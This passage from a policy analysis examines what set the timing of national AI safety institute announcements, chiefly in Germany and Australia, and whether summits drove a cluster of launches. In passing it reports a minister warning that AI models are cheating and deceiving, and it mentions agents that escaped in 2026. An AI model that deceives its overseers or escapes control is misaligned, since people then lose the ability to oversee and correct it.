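These meetings are useful to institute staff, but they offer little to a minister who wants publicity and give a head of government almost no reason to attend. The UK AI Security Institute describes the San Diego meeting as a set of technical workshops and exchanges with researchers and companies. In its account of the Seoul meeting, members demonstrated evaluation tools and compared problems in testing AI agents. The Network gave the institutes somewhere to do the joint work they had previously prepared for summits. It probably had less effect on when politicians announced new institutes, though it may have determined the date of a launch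 or two.

### Budgets and security scares

Domestic events explain the two late dates better than international events do. If domestic events set the timing, announcements would follow budgets, election promises and security scares, and would fall near a summit only by chance.

In Germany, the scare was over Anthropic's Mythos model. Wählisch writes that the planned institute gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system. The National Security Council made its decision two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported the decision together with plans to review laws for national crises, so the government was treating the institute as part of its preparation for emergencies. Later that month, *Schaffung eines AI Safety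 Institut* (2026), by the industry association KI Bundesverband, also based its case for an institute on AI-supported cyber-attacks.

Access to information about dangerous models gave Germany a further reason to act. Pralle and colleagues point out that without its own institute, Germany depends on what partner institutes abroad choose to share. The Mythos episode had shown that few governments could test such a model themselves. Bitkom (2026), another industry association, welcomed the decision because Germany was catching up with Britain, the United States and France.

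The formal announcement on 31 August settled a domestic argument over where to put the institute. Saarland and Bavaria had both campaigned for it, and Saarland had offered to pay the rent for a time, but the government chose Berlin for the first phase. The news agency report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) says the institute began work "ohne Fototermin und großen Bahnhof" (without a photo call or much fanfare). A government that wanted a summit deliverable would have publicised the launch.

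Australia's announcement also fits this pattern, though political planning triggered it rather than a scare. The government had an election promise to keep and a National AI Plan due the following week. By July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, was warning that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) presents the institute as a response to such risks. Incidents in 2026 may have made the institute easier to defend, but they can't explain its announcement, which came in November 2025.

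Budgets also mattered before Paris, which weakens this explanation. Canada's deputy prime minister announced C$50 million for an institute six weeks before the Seoul summit, in a speech published by the finance department. India announced its institute two days before its budget. Domestic timetables therefore explain individual dates well, but they explain the shift away from summits only if their influence grew or that of summits declined. Both probably happened. Mythos and the escaped agents of summer 2026 gave governments security reasons to act that they had not had in 2024, and the host of the one summit held after Paris had already announced its institute.

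### Was there ever a cluster?

Someone could argue that there is no puzzle, because a small group of allied governments agreed on an idea and carried it out at different speeds. On this view, the summits were simply where the group met, and the announcements were bound to stop once every member had made one.

The list of countries strongly supports this explanation. Of the ten countries that signed the Seoul Statement of Intent, only Italy is missing from the table. India is the only country in the table that did not sign, and its institute is also the least finished. This explanation predicts which countries would found an institute better than any theory about agendas or labels does.

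After the Seoul summit, the signatories acted one by one. Singapore designated its institute the same month, South Korea founded one after six months, and France announced INESIA after eight. Australia took 18 months and Germany a little over 24. The announcements can be read as one slow sequence, with Australia and Germany as late members of the same group.

Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had all announced institutes before they signed the Statement, so it partly described what its signatories were already doing. It did not force any signatory to announce one, and Germany did so only after Mythos.

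The rival explanation, shared commitments, also doesn't account for why Britain launched its institute at its own summit, or why France announced one ten days before hosting the Paris summit. These two cases, both involving host governments, are the best evidence that summits affected the timing. The cluster was probably real but very small, made up of a few hosts and close partners within a group that would have founded institutes anyway.

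A Dutch institute would count against the rival view, because the Netherlands did not sign the Seoul statement in its own name and Jetten's argument was that other European countries already had such a body.
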